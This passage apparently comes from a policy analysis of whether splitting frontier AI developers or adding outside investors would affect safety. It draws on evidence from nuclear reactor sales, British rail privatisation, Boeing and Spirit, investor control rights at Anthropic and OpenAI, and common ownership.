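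The effect of ring-fencing on stability is hard to isolate because higher capital requirements and new powers to close failing banks came in over the same years. An independent panel led by Keith Skeoch, a former fund-management executive, reported in 2022 that the benefits of ring-fencing would shrink as those powers improved. The government has since loosened the rules. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion and exempted groups that do little trading, and in July 2025 it announced a further review.

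### Nuclear reactors

American electricity offers a cleaner comparison, because only some of the country's reactors changed owners. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities usually owned the reactors, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Many states then opened their markets to competition. According to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, almost half of the 103 reactors went to independent producers that sold power at market prices. This was a form of vertical separation, because it separated power generation from the regulated business of delivering electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would compromise safety to raise profits.

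Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. The comparison removes national trends, such as stricter inspections everywhere, and she also adjusted for the reactors' size and technology. Hausman used four measures of safety:

- "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
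- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare, but the results held up when she varied her method. The reactors also ran more, which would normally create more chances for something to go wrong. Generation rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

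The improvement may have been smaller than this suggests. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on initiating events and corrected what they saw as errors in data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman replied in a two-page *Comment* (2019). The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore doubtful, but neither analysis found evidence that the sales made them more dangerous.

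Hausman argues that safety improved because an accident costs an independent producer more than it costs a utility. A reactor that sells power at market prices is very profitable while running and earns nothing while idle. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs may lose much less from a shutdown.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour. Each day offline costs its owner $480,000 in lost profit, so a three-day repair costs $1.44 million and a 90-day shutdown ordered by the regulator would cost $43.2 million. The repair pays for itself if it has more than a 1-in-30 chance of preventing such a shutdown. If the regulator never closed reactors, the owner would have much less reason to make the repair, and might keep running a reactor it had doubts about to avoid the lost profit.

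Hausman thinks the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Profit alone gives a producer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because its liability is limited. She adds that an owner whose plant is about to close for good might skip repairs, which matches the charter value argument about banks.

Besides changing the owners, the sales changed how the reactors earned money and the size of the companies that ran them, which makes the result harder to apply to an AI breakup. A utility that kept its reactors but had to sell their power at market prices might have improved just as much. Davis and Wolfram also report that most companies used to own only one or two reactors, while the three largest later controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A sale therefore often moved a reactor from a small operator to a specialist with more experience,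 whereas splitting a frontier developer would usually move models and staff into a smaller company.

The buyer's identity probably matters a great deal. Safety varies widely between companies even in dangerous, strictly regulated industries, as Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen note in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found large and lasting differences between countries in reactor reliability. American reactors ran more reliably than those in other rich countries, including some that had restructured their electricity markets earlier. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but these differences make it unlikely that restructuring alone produced the American results.

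These data cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. If the true chance were one in 10,000 per reactor each year, fifty reactors would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one meltdown in a decade. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would rise to about 10 percent, and a decade without a meltdown would still be the most likely outcome. Hausman assumes that small incidents and disasters rise and fall together. That is plausible for reactors, where a worn pump can cause either, but less so for AI. A developer could reduce everyday errors without learning anything about whether its models would help someone build a weapon.

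### Railways

British Rail, the state company that ran both trains and tracks, had been reducing its accident rate for decades when the government began splitting it into about 100 organisations and privatising them in April 1994. Railtrack took over the tracks and signals, other companies ran the trains, and contractors maintained the tracks. The OECD review lists several ways such a change could harm safety. Companies might not know who is responsible for what, important warnings might get lost between them, inexperienced operators might enter the industry, and private owners might spend less on safety.

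The Hatfield derailment seemed to confirm some of these fears. On 17 October 2000, a high-speed train from London to Leeds came off the tracks at about 185 kilometres an hour. Four people died and 70 were injured, according to the Health and Safety Commission's *RECOMMENDATIONS BY THE HATFIELD INVESTIGATION BOARD* (2002). The immediate cause was a broken rail, which the rail regulator's final report, quoted by the North Mymms History Project (2023), blamed on many fatigue cracks already in the metal.

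People in the industry knew the rail was in bad condition. BreakingNews.ie, reporting on the official investigation, said there were already proposals to replace it and that someone had inspected it by eye in the week before the accident. The rail broke into more than 300 pieces. Railtrack's ultrasonic equipment for finding defects did not appear to have been designed for cracks of this kind. Railtrack had overall responsibility for the track, but the engineering company Balfour Beatty maintained it. *Remembering Hatfield*, a retrospective from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's own safety body, describes the blame as collective because companies had been warned about the site and had not acted.

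The official inquiry into the Hatfield crash blamed the contractor's failures and Railtrack's poor supervision. Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, argues that much of the blame lies with how privatisation divided responsibility. The two explanations are compatible. A single company can also neglect a cracked rail, but its chief engineer can order a replacement without negotiating with another company over who pays and when the line will close.

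After the Hatfield crash, Railtrack didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it slowed trains across the country while it looked for them. The cost helped drive it into administration, a form of insolvency protection, in October 2001. Its successor, Network Rail, has no shareholders to pay. Network Rail later brought track maintenance back in-house, which reversed part of the split and removed the handover between owner and contractor that had gone wrong at Hatfield.

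Accident statistics give a more favourable picture. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, estimated how fast each type of accident had been declining per train-kilometre under British Rail, then extended those trends beyond 1994 to predict what would have happened without privatisation. The table compares his predictions with the record of the next nine or ten years and gives the standard error of each difference. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than twice its standard error could plausibly be due to chance.

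| Type of accident | Expected number on British Rail's trend | Actual number | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train (excluding trespassers) | 319 | 209 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
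| Significant train accidents, mostly without deaths | 1,146 | 915 | −231 | 55 |

Every type of accident was less common than expected, and two of the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Only the number of deaths in train collisions and derailments was higher than expected, at 59 against 39.6. The excess comes from one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31 people. The excess could easily be due to chance, and Evans saw no specific link between that accident and privatisation.

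Evans also explains why detailed accounts of Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove can mislead. The journalist Christian Wolmar used such accounts to argue that neither accident would have happened under British Rail. Evans grants that this is plausible, but adds that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Accidents that a reorganisation prevents can't be investigated because they never happen, so case studies cover only the ones it causes. The same bias will affect judgements of a divided AI developer. If one successor has a serious accident, critics will easily find a missing handover between the companies, but no one will know what would have happened at the original company.

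His statistics are weakest for the worst accidents, which matter most to the analogy with AI. He expected 10.8 fatal collisions and derailments, and a clear sign of harm would have required about 21, so privatisation could have raised the risk of such accidents by half without his method detecting it. The method also assumes that British Rail would have kept improving at the old rate. He gives privatisation too much credit if better signalling would have sped up that improvement, and too little if the cheapest improvements had already been made.

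Stricter supervision may explain much of the good result. The Railway Inspectorate, the government's safety regulator, had about 35 staff through the 1980s, about 70 by the start of privatisation and 200 by March 2006. Before privatisation it had worked mostly by persuasion, because a public company was supposed to regulate itself. Evans's figures cover a railway with both private owners and a growing inspectorate, so they can't show what private owners would have done under the old inspectorate.

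Some of the new safety arrangements failed and needed replacing. At first the inspectorate approved Railtrack's *safety case*, a document that explains how a company will control its risks, and Railtrack approved the train operators' safety cases. Railtrack also set binding standards for the operators, which were its paying customers. By the late 1990s this looked like an obvious conflict of interest. The inspectorate began approving the operators' safety cases itself in 2000, and an independent board took over the standards in 2003. A breakup order that let Google's cloud business set safety rules for an independent DeepMind would create a similar conflict, and a worse one if Google also trained competing models.

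Japan split its national railway differently in 1987. It created a freight company and regional passenger companies that owned their tracks and ran their own trains, so most safety decisions stayed within one organisation. Train accidents per train-kilometre had been falling by about 5 percent a year, and afterwards they fell slightly below that trend, though the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Evans, who also did this analysis, counted accidents rather than deaths, so the Amagasaki derailment of 2005, which killed 107 people, counts the same as a minor derailment that hurt nobody. The figures show that the regional split didn't make accidents more frequent, but they are almost useless for judging whether it made disasters more likely.

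Britain now plans to bring track and trains back under one public body, Great British Railways, according to the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill*. The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons in November 2025 and in the House of Lords in June 2026, and expects the new body to start work about 12 months after the bill becomes law. The stated reasons are fragmentation, complicated fares and poor accountability, so the plan isn't evidence that separation made trains less safe. It does show that a split can cause other problems even when the accident record is good.

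### Aircraft

Boeing's sale of its factory in Wichita, Kansas, is the closest of these cases to a company choosing to sell off part of its own production. In 2005 Boeing sold the factory and two smaller plants in Oklahoma to Onex, a Canadian investment firm. Boeing wanted to buy parts more cheaply and concentrate on designing and assembling aircraft. The plants became Spirit AeroSystems, which continued to make the fuselage of the 737, Boeing's best-selling airliner, and later also supplied Boeing's rival Airbus.

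On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit that an airline doesn't need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. The fuselage had arrived from Spirit with faulty rivets near the plug, and Boeing's workers opened the plug so that a Spirit team at Boeing's factory could repair them. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed a part, but nobody made one. Someone then closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector knew that it needed checking.

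In June 2025 the board named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers as the probable cause. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, had contributed by failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the same procedure.

The 2005 sale had some influence on these events. Spirit shipped a defective fuselage, two companies' employees worked on the same part of the aircraft, and each group could assume that the other was responsible for the plug. But an undivided Boeing could also have sent bad rivets from Wichita to its assembly line, and the bolts disappeared in Boeing's own factory under its own procedure. The sale had nothing to do with the worst 737 MAX accidents, two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people after a flight-control system that Boeing had designed repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

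Spirit made every 737 fuselage after the sale, so there are also no similar fuselages from Boeing-owned plants to compare them with. Spirit's finances make the effect of the sale even harder to isolate. The company lost money every year from 2020 to 2024, after the grounding of the 737 MAX and the pandemic had cut its orders. A supplier that is losing money has a strong reason to ship a fuselage on time and fix it later, whether or not its customer used to own it.

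Boeing agreed in July 2024 to buy Spirit back and completed the purchase in December 2025, while Airbus took over the work that Spirit did for it. Boeing presented the deal as a way to improve safety and quality. But in March 2024, 21 months before the purchase was complete, Boeing had begun inspecting fuselages in Wichita before shipment and refusing those that didn't meet its standards. The FAA had also limited 737 production to 38 aircraft a month. If defects continue to fall, the change of owner will be only one of several possible explanations.

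### What the better outcomes had in common

Four conditions seem to distinguish the reactor sales, which went fairly well, from the troubles at Hatfield and Boeing. This list is an inference from a few cases that also differ in many other ways, so someone else could reasonably draw up a different one.

| Condition | American reactors after the sales | British track before Hatfield | Boeing and Spirit before 2024 |
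|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector with access and power | Federal inspectors based at the plants; the regulator can close a reactor | A small inspectorate supervising many new companies | FAA inspectors failed to correct repeated problems |
| A clear owner for each hazard | The reactor's operator | Railtrack on paper; contractors in daily work | Boeing for the finished aircraft; less clear during shared repairs |
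| Safety-critical handovers | Few, because the whole plant moved to the new owner | Many | Many |
| Effect of stopping work on profit | Large losses, and larger ones after an ordered shutdown | Railtrack had to compensate train operators when it closed a line | Late fuselages delayed Spirit's income |

Inspectors' power matters as much as their number. British rail inspectors could investigate Railtrack but relied on it to supervise the train operators, and American regulators knew about Boeing's problems but did not get them fixed. A government that split a frontier developer would need more expert inspectors just when both successor companies were trying to hire the same people.

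Someone must also be clearly responsible for each danger, and a contract may not be enough to ensure this. If Alphabet sold DeepMind but kept using its models in Google's search engine, both companies could see signs that criminals were misusing them. Google would have the users' messages, while DeepMind would know how to retrain the model. Unless the break-up order made one company responsible for acting, each could wait for the other. Similarly, several organisations received warnings about the rail at Hatfield, but none of them replaced it.

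A split causes the least trouble when little safety work crosses the boundary between the resulting companies. A nuclear power station could change owners almost intact because it has its own operators, engineers, equipment and emergency plans. Separating track from trains is harder because the companies running them have to coordinate every time a train runs. Splitting a frontier AI developer would be more like splitting a railway, since the people who train a model, test it, protect its weights and watch for misuse have to share information every day. Spinning off a whole AI business with all of these people would therefore be safer than dividing its laboratory in two. DeepMind would be harder to separate than a reactor because Google employees outside DeepMind do some of this work.

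The fourth condition, the threat of lost income, can improve or harm safety. A reactor's owner has good reason to make repairs that prevent long shutdowns. But Railtrack, which had to pay compensation when it closed a line, had a reason to delay replacing rails, and Spirit had a reason to ship fuselages with known defects. The threat seems to improve safety only if neglect is likely to cost more than a planned stop. An AI developer that took its model offline for repairs would lose sales and might also lose its lead, while the chance of being ordered to shut the model down is currently small.

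The owner also needs enough money to act. American railways were private throughout the twentieth century, but in the 1960s many were in financial trouble and neglected their tracks, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. The economist Ian Savage, whose study the OECD review summarises, found that safety improved after the government let railways set their own prices. He attributes the improvement to the recovery in profits, which allowed railways to invest, and to a federal safety agency with new powers, which made sure they invested.

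A government could provide inspectors and assign responsibility for each hazard without changing who owns a developer, and a split usually adds handovers. Only the effect of a stoppage on profit depends much on how a company is owned and paid. But prices and owners changed together when the reactors were sold, so the sales can't show that a new owner was necessary.

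## How outside investors can influence a developer's safety decisions

An outside investment leaves a developer's models, staff and testing in one organisation, so it doesn't add handovers like those that went wrong at Hatfield and Boeing. But it makes the developer safer only if the investor has some power over the company and wants to use that power to make it more cautious.

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its influence over a developer. *Control rights* are an investor's powers to vote, appoint directors, veto decisions or demand information. A company can grant these rights to a body that has no claim on its profits, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It can also sell shares without control rights, as Anthropic did to Amazon.

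The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best public survey of what investors have obtained. This staff report covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It draws on internal documents that the companies had to hand over, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes. According to the FTC, the cloud companies received significant equity, some rights to share in revenue, and promises that the developers would spend billions on their clouds. They also got certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to exclude competitors. The published version blacks out some details, and the staff were studying competition, not safety.

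### Votes, board seats, vetoes and information

An investor who wants to influence safety decisions by voting needs voting shares and enough allies for a majority. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but the board and its managers decide when to release a model. An investor who wanted longer testing would therefore have to elect directors who agreed, which might take until the next annual meeting. A majority that wanted faster growth could also vote out cautious directors.

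An investor can influence safety decisions more directly through a board seat, which requires a right to nominate a director or enough votes to elect one. A director can ask for test results, propose an outside review and vote against a release, though on a board of seven she needs three colleagues to vote with her for a majority. She owes her loyalty to the company, not the investor that chose her, but a director from a cloud company might still find the case for an early release persuasive because a popular model increases the cloud company's sales. If the cloud company also trains its own models, the Clayton Act's limits on shared directors may prevent it from having the seat.

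A veto requires a contract or a special share. Private companies often promise not to sell the business or issue new classes of stock without their investors' consent. A developer could similarly promise to get an investor's consent before releasing a model that outside testers think could help a novice build a biological weapon. But a veto can also speed up development, because an investor who can veto the annual budget could block a plan to move computing power from products to safety research.

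Information rights let an investor see documents that the public can't. A general right to financial information might produce monthly accounts but no test results, so the investor needs a clause that names the documents, and staff who can understand them. An investor that learns of a failed test before a release can still object to the release. Sharing information is most dangerous when the investor is also a competitor, because an investor that learns the developer is ahead may rush its own models. The FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

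### Money in stages, computing power and the threat to sell

An investor can promise a large sum but pay each part only when the developer reaches a milestone. This gives the investor the most influence when the developer is short of cash. One milestone could be an outside audit showing that thieves would struggle to steal the model's weights. The known milestones at Anthropic are commercial. AMD, a chip designer, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Terms like these reward a developer for growing on schedule, so a long pause could delay its funding.

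Anthropic's listing weakened the influence that Google and AMD had through conditional funding. In a private sale alongside the public offering, Google paid about $10 billion for shares and AMD paid $2.5 billion. Both payments counted towards money they had already promised to invest if Anthropic met milestones, so Anthropic no longer has to meet them to get that $12.5 billion. It can still get another $10 billion from Google and up to $2.5 billion from AMD under their agreements, but it kept about $117 billion from the two sales and could probably manage without that money.

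A supplier of computing power can influence a developer without owning shares if the developer depends on it and their contract lets it suspend service or withhold new capacity. For example, it could refuse to host a model that outsiders haven't tested. But a cloud company earns more when a developer uses more computing, and fixed payments give the developer a reason to release products sooner. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month.

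Anthropic can afford this for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so with the new money it could pay at that rate for about three and a half years without any revenue. Its total commitments are far larger, so a long delay would be harder to afford later if revenue fell short. Suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, but Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that suppliers have used them to pressure the company.

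An investor's threat to sell its shares works only if it is free to sell and the company cares about its share price, usually because the company plans to issue more shares or pays its staff in them. Investors who fear an accident can make this threat, but so can investors who want faster growth. The buyer of the shares may also care less about safety than the seller did. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that ethical investors who sell their shares have had little effect on companies' cost of capital, because other investors buy the shares.

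Investors in Anthropic mostly can't use the threat of selling yet. Holders of more than 0.5 percent can't sell some or all of their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, according to The Tech Portal. If Amazon or Google sells its non-voting shares to an unrelated buyer, they will generally become voting shares, giving the buyer more formal power than the seller had.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

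Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board. On 17 November, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

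Microsoft influenced the outcome without a control right. It had money, chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI's employees could expect to continue their work at Microsoft. Their willingness to leave mattered at least as much as Microsoft's offer to hire them. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the dispute endangered a planned sale of their shares.

It is less clear whether investors overrode a decision about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dispute for OpenAI's new board, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, a board that dismissed a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model would be vulnerable to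 the same threat.

Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on the board, which let it attend meetings. It gave up the seat in July 2024 while antitrust regulators were examining the partnership.

OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization left its foundation in charge of appointing the directors. According to summaries by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025), their new agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, so Microsoft could no longer claim each new contract before its competitors. This made it easier for OpenAI to find another supplier, but in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

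The agreement also changed who decides when OpenAI has achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI could previously decide this alone and might have used the decision to end or change Microsoft's rights. The new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The panel's role was to settle a commercial question, and it had no stated power to delay a dangerous model.

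Under the published terms of its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI gained permission to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. An investor's contract can therefore limit what a developer releases. Such a limit could be valuable because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. But the published summary doesn't state the criteria, and a limit designed to protect Microsoft's sales could block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one.

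Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*. In most of the race models, an investor that becomes another competitor makes the industry less careful, even if its investment improves the original developer.

When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the announcements didn't change the October terms. Microsoft's bargaining position probably weakened anyway, because a developer with money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank depends less on the goodwill of any one backer.

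### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google can't use their shares to elect any of Anthropic's directors. The company's trust elects four of the seven. The founders' special share decides the election of the other three and the votes on shareholder proposals, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Public shareholders could still decide a question if the founders disagreed. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and a majority normally decides. If there is no majority, the special share generally follows the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if three founders supported a proposal for more outside testing, three opposed it and one abstained, the proposal would normally pass if the public shareholders voted for it by 60 to 40.

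The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power, but it is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people willing to act, and by then the release might already have happened. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, so shareholders can't install a trustee who wants faster growth or one who knows more about AI risk. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

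Anthropic's listing gave outside investors new ways to influence the company, even without control of it. As a public company, Anthropic has to disclose its main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Its prospectus devotes about 94 pages to risks and warns that the company might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The threat of a lawsuit should discourage false claims about testing. But it doesn't require the company to test more, and lawyers may advise the company to make fewer specific promises.

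Listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue over Anthropic's public benefit duties. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to enforce such duties at a private company must together own at least 2 percent of it. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at its offer price. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need the full 2 percent, worth about $25 billion at its latest valuation. But such a lawsuit would be hard to win, because courts generally accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest unless it was plainly unreasonable.

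Public investors may also push for speed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would value the stock less because of Anthropic's public benefit status. The founders' special share lets them outvote these investors for now. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would have staggered three-year terms, so even an investor with a majority of the votes would need several years to replace all of those directors.

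### Public shareholders at the larger companies

Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can already vote on proposals about AI. These votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore them. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their AI products would spread false information. The proposal won about 21 percent of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023, then about 18 percent at Alphabet and 17 percent at Meta in mid-2024. A 2024 proposal for Amazon's board to create a committee on AI won about 10 percent.

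Founder control explains part of the low support at Alphabet and Meta. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes, so the 17 percent of all votes that supported the proposal made up at least 44 percent of the votes he didn't control. Even if every other shareholder had supported it, the proposal would have lost by about 61 to 39. Alphabet's founders had about 51 percent, so at least 37 percent of the other votes were for its proposal. But Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, and their shareholders still rejected the proposals by wide margins.

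None of these proposals was a request to delay a model or set a limit on dangerous abilities. Shareholders might support such a request even less, because a delay or limit would cost the company more than a report, but they might support it more if a major accident had already hurt the share price.

Meta is also an example of shareholders raising a safety problem before it became expensive. According to The Straits Times, the company spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The activists had a strong financial argument but couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, and nobody knows whether accepting their proposals would have avoided the payment.

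### A government stake

A government could be a different kind of investor, because it is responsible for people an accident would harm. By June 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both expressed interest in American public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026). The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake. The stake would have been worth nearly $43 billion at the time, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

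Altman suggested that Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI should give up similar stakes. The shares might go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents an annual dividend from oil revenue. The plan would need approval from Congress, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The talks were at an early stage, and the government had not confirmed them. Anthropic had proposed sharing the profits differently, through a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*.

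The main aim of these plans was to share AI's profits with the public, and reports of them mention no safety conditions. The government's stake in the chip maker Intel suggests what such conditions could look like. In 2025 the government took nearly 10 percent of Intel without a board seat, and it can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. A similar clause at an AI developer could punish the existing owners if the developer broke a security commitment, by letting the government buy more shares at a low price.

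The government also has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. A golden share in a frontier developer could require the company to get the government's consent before releasing a model that had failed a safety test. That veto would add far more to safety than a passive 5 percent stake. But a licensing law could give the government the same veto over every developer without making it a part-owner of any.

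Owning a stake in a developer could also make the government a weaker regulator. Critics have warned of this conflict of interest (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If an order to delay a model reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6.25 billion. Trump has boasted that the government's $8.9 billion Intel stake is now worth over $60 billion, and a president who measures success by the value of such stakes might hesitate to give that order.

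The government has also influenced releases without owning any shares. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model at the administration's request. Around the same time, the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models over national security concerns.

### An investor with a stake in every lab

An investor that owns shares in several competing labs has a reason to want all of them to slow down. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of three equally matched labs competing for a prize worth 90, and each lab has other business worth 30. One lab can cut its testing to move faster, which would raise its chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2 but add a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves all three labs worthless.

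| | All three at the same speed | One lab speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab that speeds up | 30 + 90/3 = 60 | 0.95 × (30 + 90/2) = 71.25 |
| Value of each other lab | 30 + 90/3 = 60 | 0.95 × (30 + 90/4) = 49.875 |
| Value of all three | 180 | 0.95 × 180 = 171 |

An investor that owned only the faster lab would gain 11.25. The common investor's holdings would fall from 18 to 17.1, because the faster lab improves its odds at the expense of the other two and adds a risk to all three. The sole owner would accept up to a 20 percent chance of disaster, while the common investor would reject any increase in risk that didn't also raise the labs' total value.

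The benefit is smaller if a disaster would ruin only the lab that caused it. The other two would still compete for the prize, so the value of all three would fall only to 178.5. Common ownership therefore gives the strongest reason for caution when an accident would hurt the whole industry, for example if governments responded by banning the most advanced models.

Unequal stakes can reverse the result. Suppose an investor wholly owns one lab and holds 13.4 percent of another, as Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. If its own lab sped up, the investor would gain 11.25 from that lab and lose about 1.4 from the other. If the other lab sped up, it would gain about 1.5 from that lab and lose 10.1 from its own. It would therefore want its own lab to speed up while the other stayed careful. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have a clearer reason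 to want both to slow down. But they also sell the labs computing power or chips, and a race increases those sales. Jayapal's proposed ban on holding shares in other AI companies would remove both the conflict of interest and the reason for caution.

The common investor may be unable to act on its preference if it has no general vote, as with Amazon and Google at Anthropic. It would then have to rely on its contracts, private persuasion or money the developer still needs.

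The investor also counts only its own losses. Suppose that speeding up would raise the labs' total value by a tenth, from 180 to 198, because profits would arrive sooner, but would carry a 5% risk of a disaster that wipes out that value and costs the public 1,000. The labs would then be worth 0.95 × 198 = 188.1 on average, so even the common investor would want to speed up. The labs' owners would gain an average of 8.1, while the public would lose an average of 50. Common ownership removes the incentive to race at other shareholders' expense, but the investor still ignores harm to everyone else.

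Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because an investor who discourages developers from racing at the expense of safety may also discourage them from competing on price. In 2018, the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether common ownership affects prices by studying US airlines, which share many large shareholders. They estimated that it had raised fares by about 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Part of their evidence came from BlackRock's purchase of another fund manager in 2009, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others for reasons largely unrelated to fares.

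Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. The original measure combined investors' shareholdings with the airlines' shares of passengers on each route. They found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares rather than from who owned the airlines, and passenger shares can change with fares for many other reasons. On their reading, the airline data give no evidence that common owners reduce competition. If they are right, there is less reason for antitrust concern, but common owners are also less likely to be able to slow an AI race merely by holding shares.

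An investor that asked competing labs to slow down would face a greater legal risk. It could lose the Clayton Act's exemption for shares held solely as an investment, and a court might treat its requests as a way for the labs to coordinate. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming that the fund managers had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production for environmental reasons. The fund managers denied this, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. An investor would take less legal risk by asking each lab separately to meet a published testing standard than by asking them all to release fewer models.

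## What outside investors did to risk and safety in banks, nursing homes and factories

An investor with power over an AI developer could demand longer testing or a faster release. Economists haven't yet measured which demand is more common, but they have studied how outside investors affected risk at banks, patients in nursing homes and hospitals, and workers in factories. Some of these investors made matters worse and others improved them, and much of the difference seems to depend on who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

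### Foreign investors in China's state banks

The investments most like those in AI developers took place in China. In the early 2000s, four state-owned banks dominated Chinese banking and held huge amounts of bad debt, much of it owed by failing state companies. The government took much of this debt off the banks' books, gave the banks new capital and invited foreign companies to buy minority stakes. In 2005 Bank of America agreed to pay $3 billion for about 9 percent of China Construction Bank, and a group led by Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) agreed to pay $3.1 billion for 10 percent of Bank of China. Goldman Sachs, Allianz and American Express invested in a third bank in 2006.

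The government wanted the investors' expertise more than their money. The investors were supposed to teach the banks to judge borrowers, control risk and sell new products such as credit cards. In return, they gained a foothold in a fast-growing market.

Berger, Hasan and Zhou (2009), in *Bank ownership and efficiency in China*, tried to predict the results from data on Chinese banks between 1994 and 2003. The four big state banks were by far the least efficient, and foreign banks were the most efficient. Banks with a minority foreign owner were significantly more efficient than similar banks without one. But the data end before the large deals, so these minority stakes were in smaller banks, and foreign investors may have chosen banks that were already improving.

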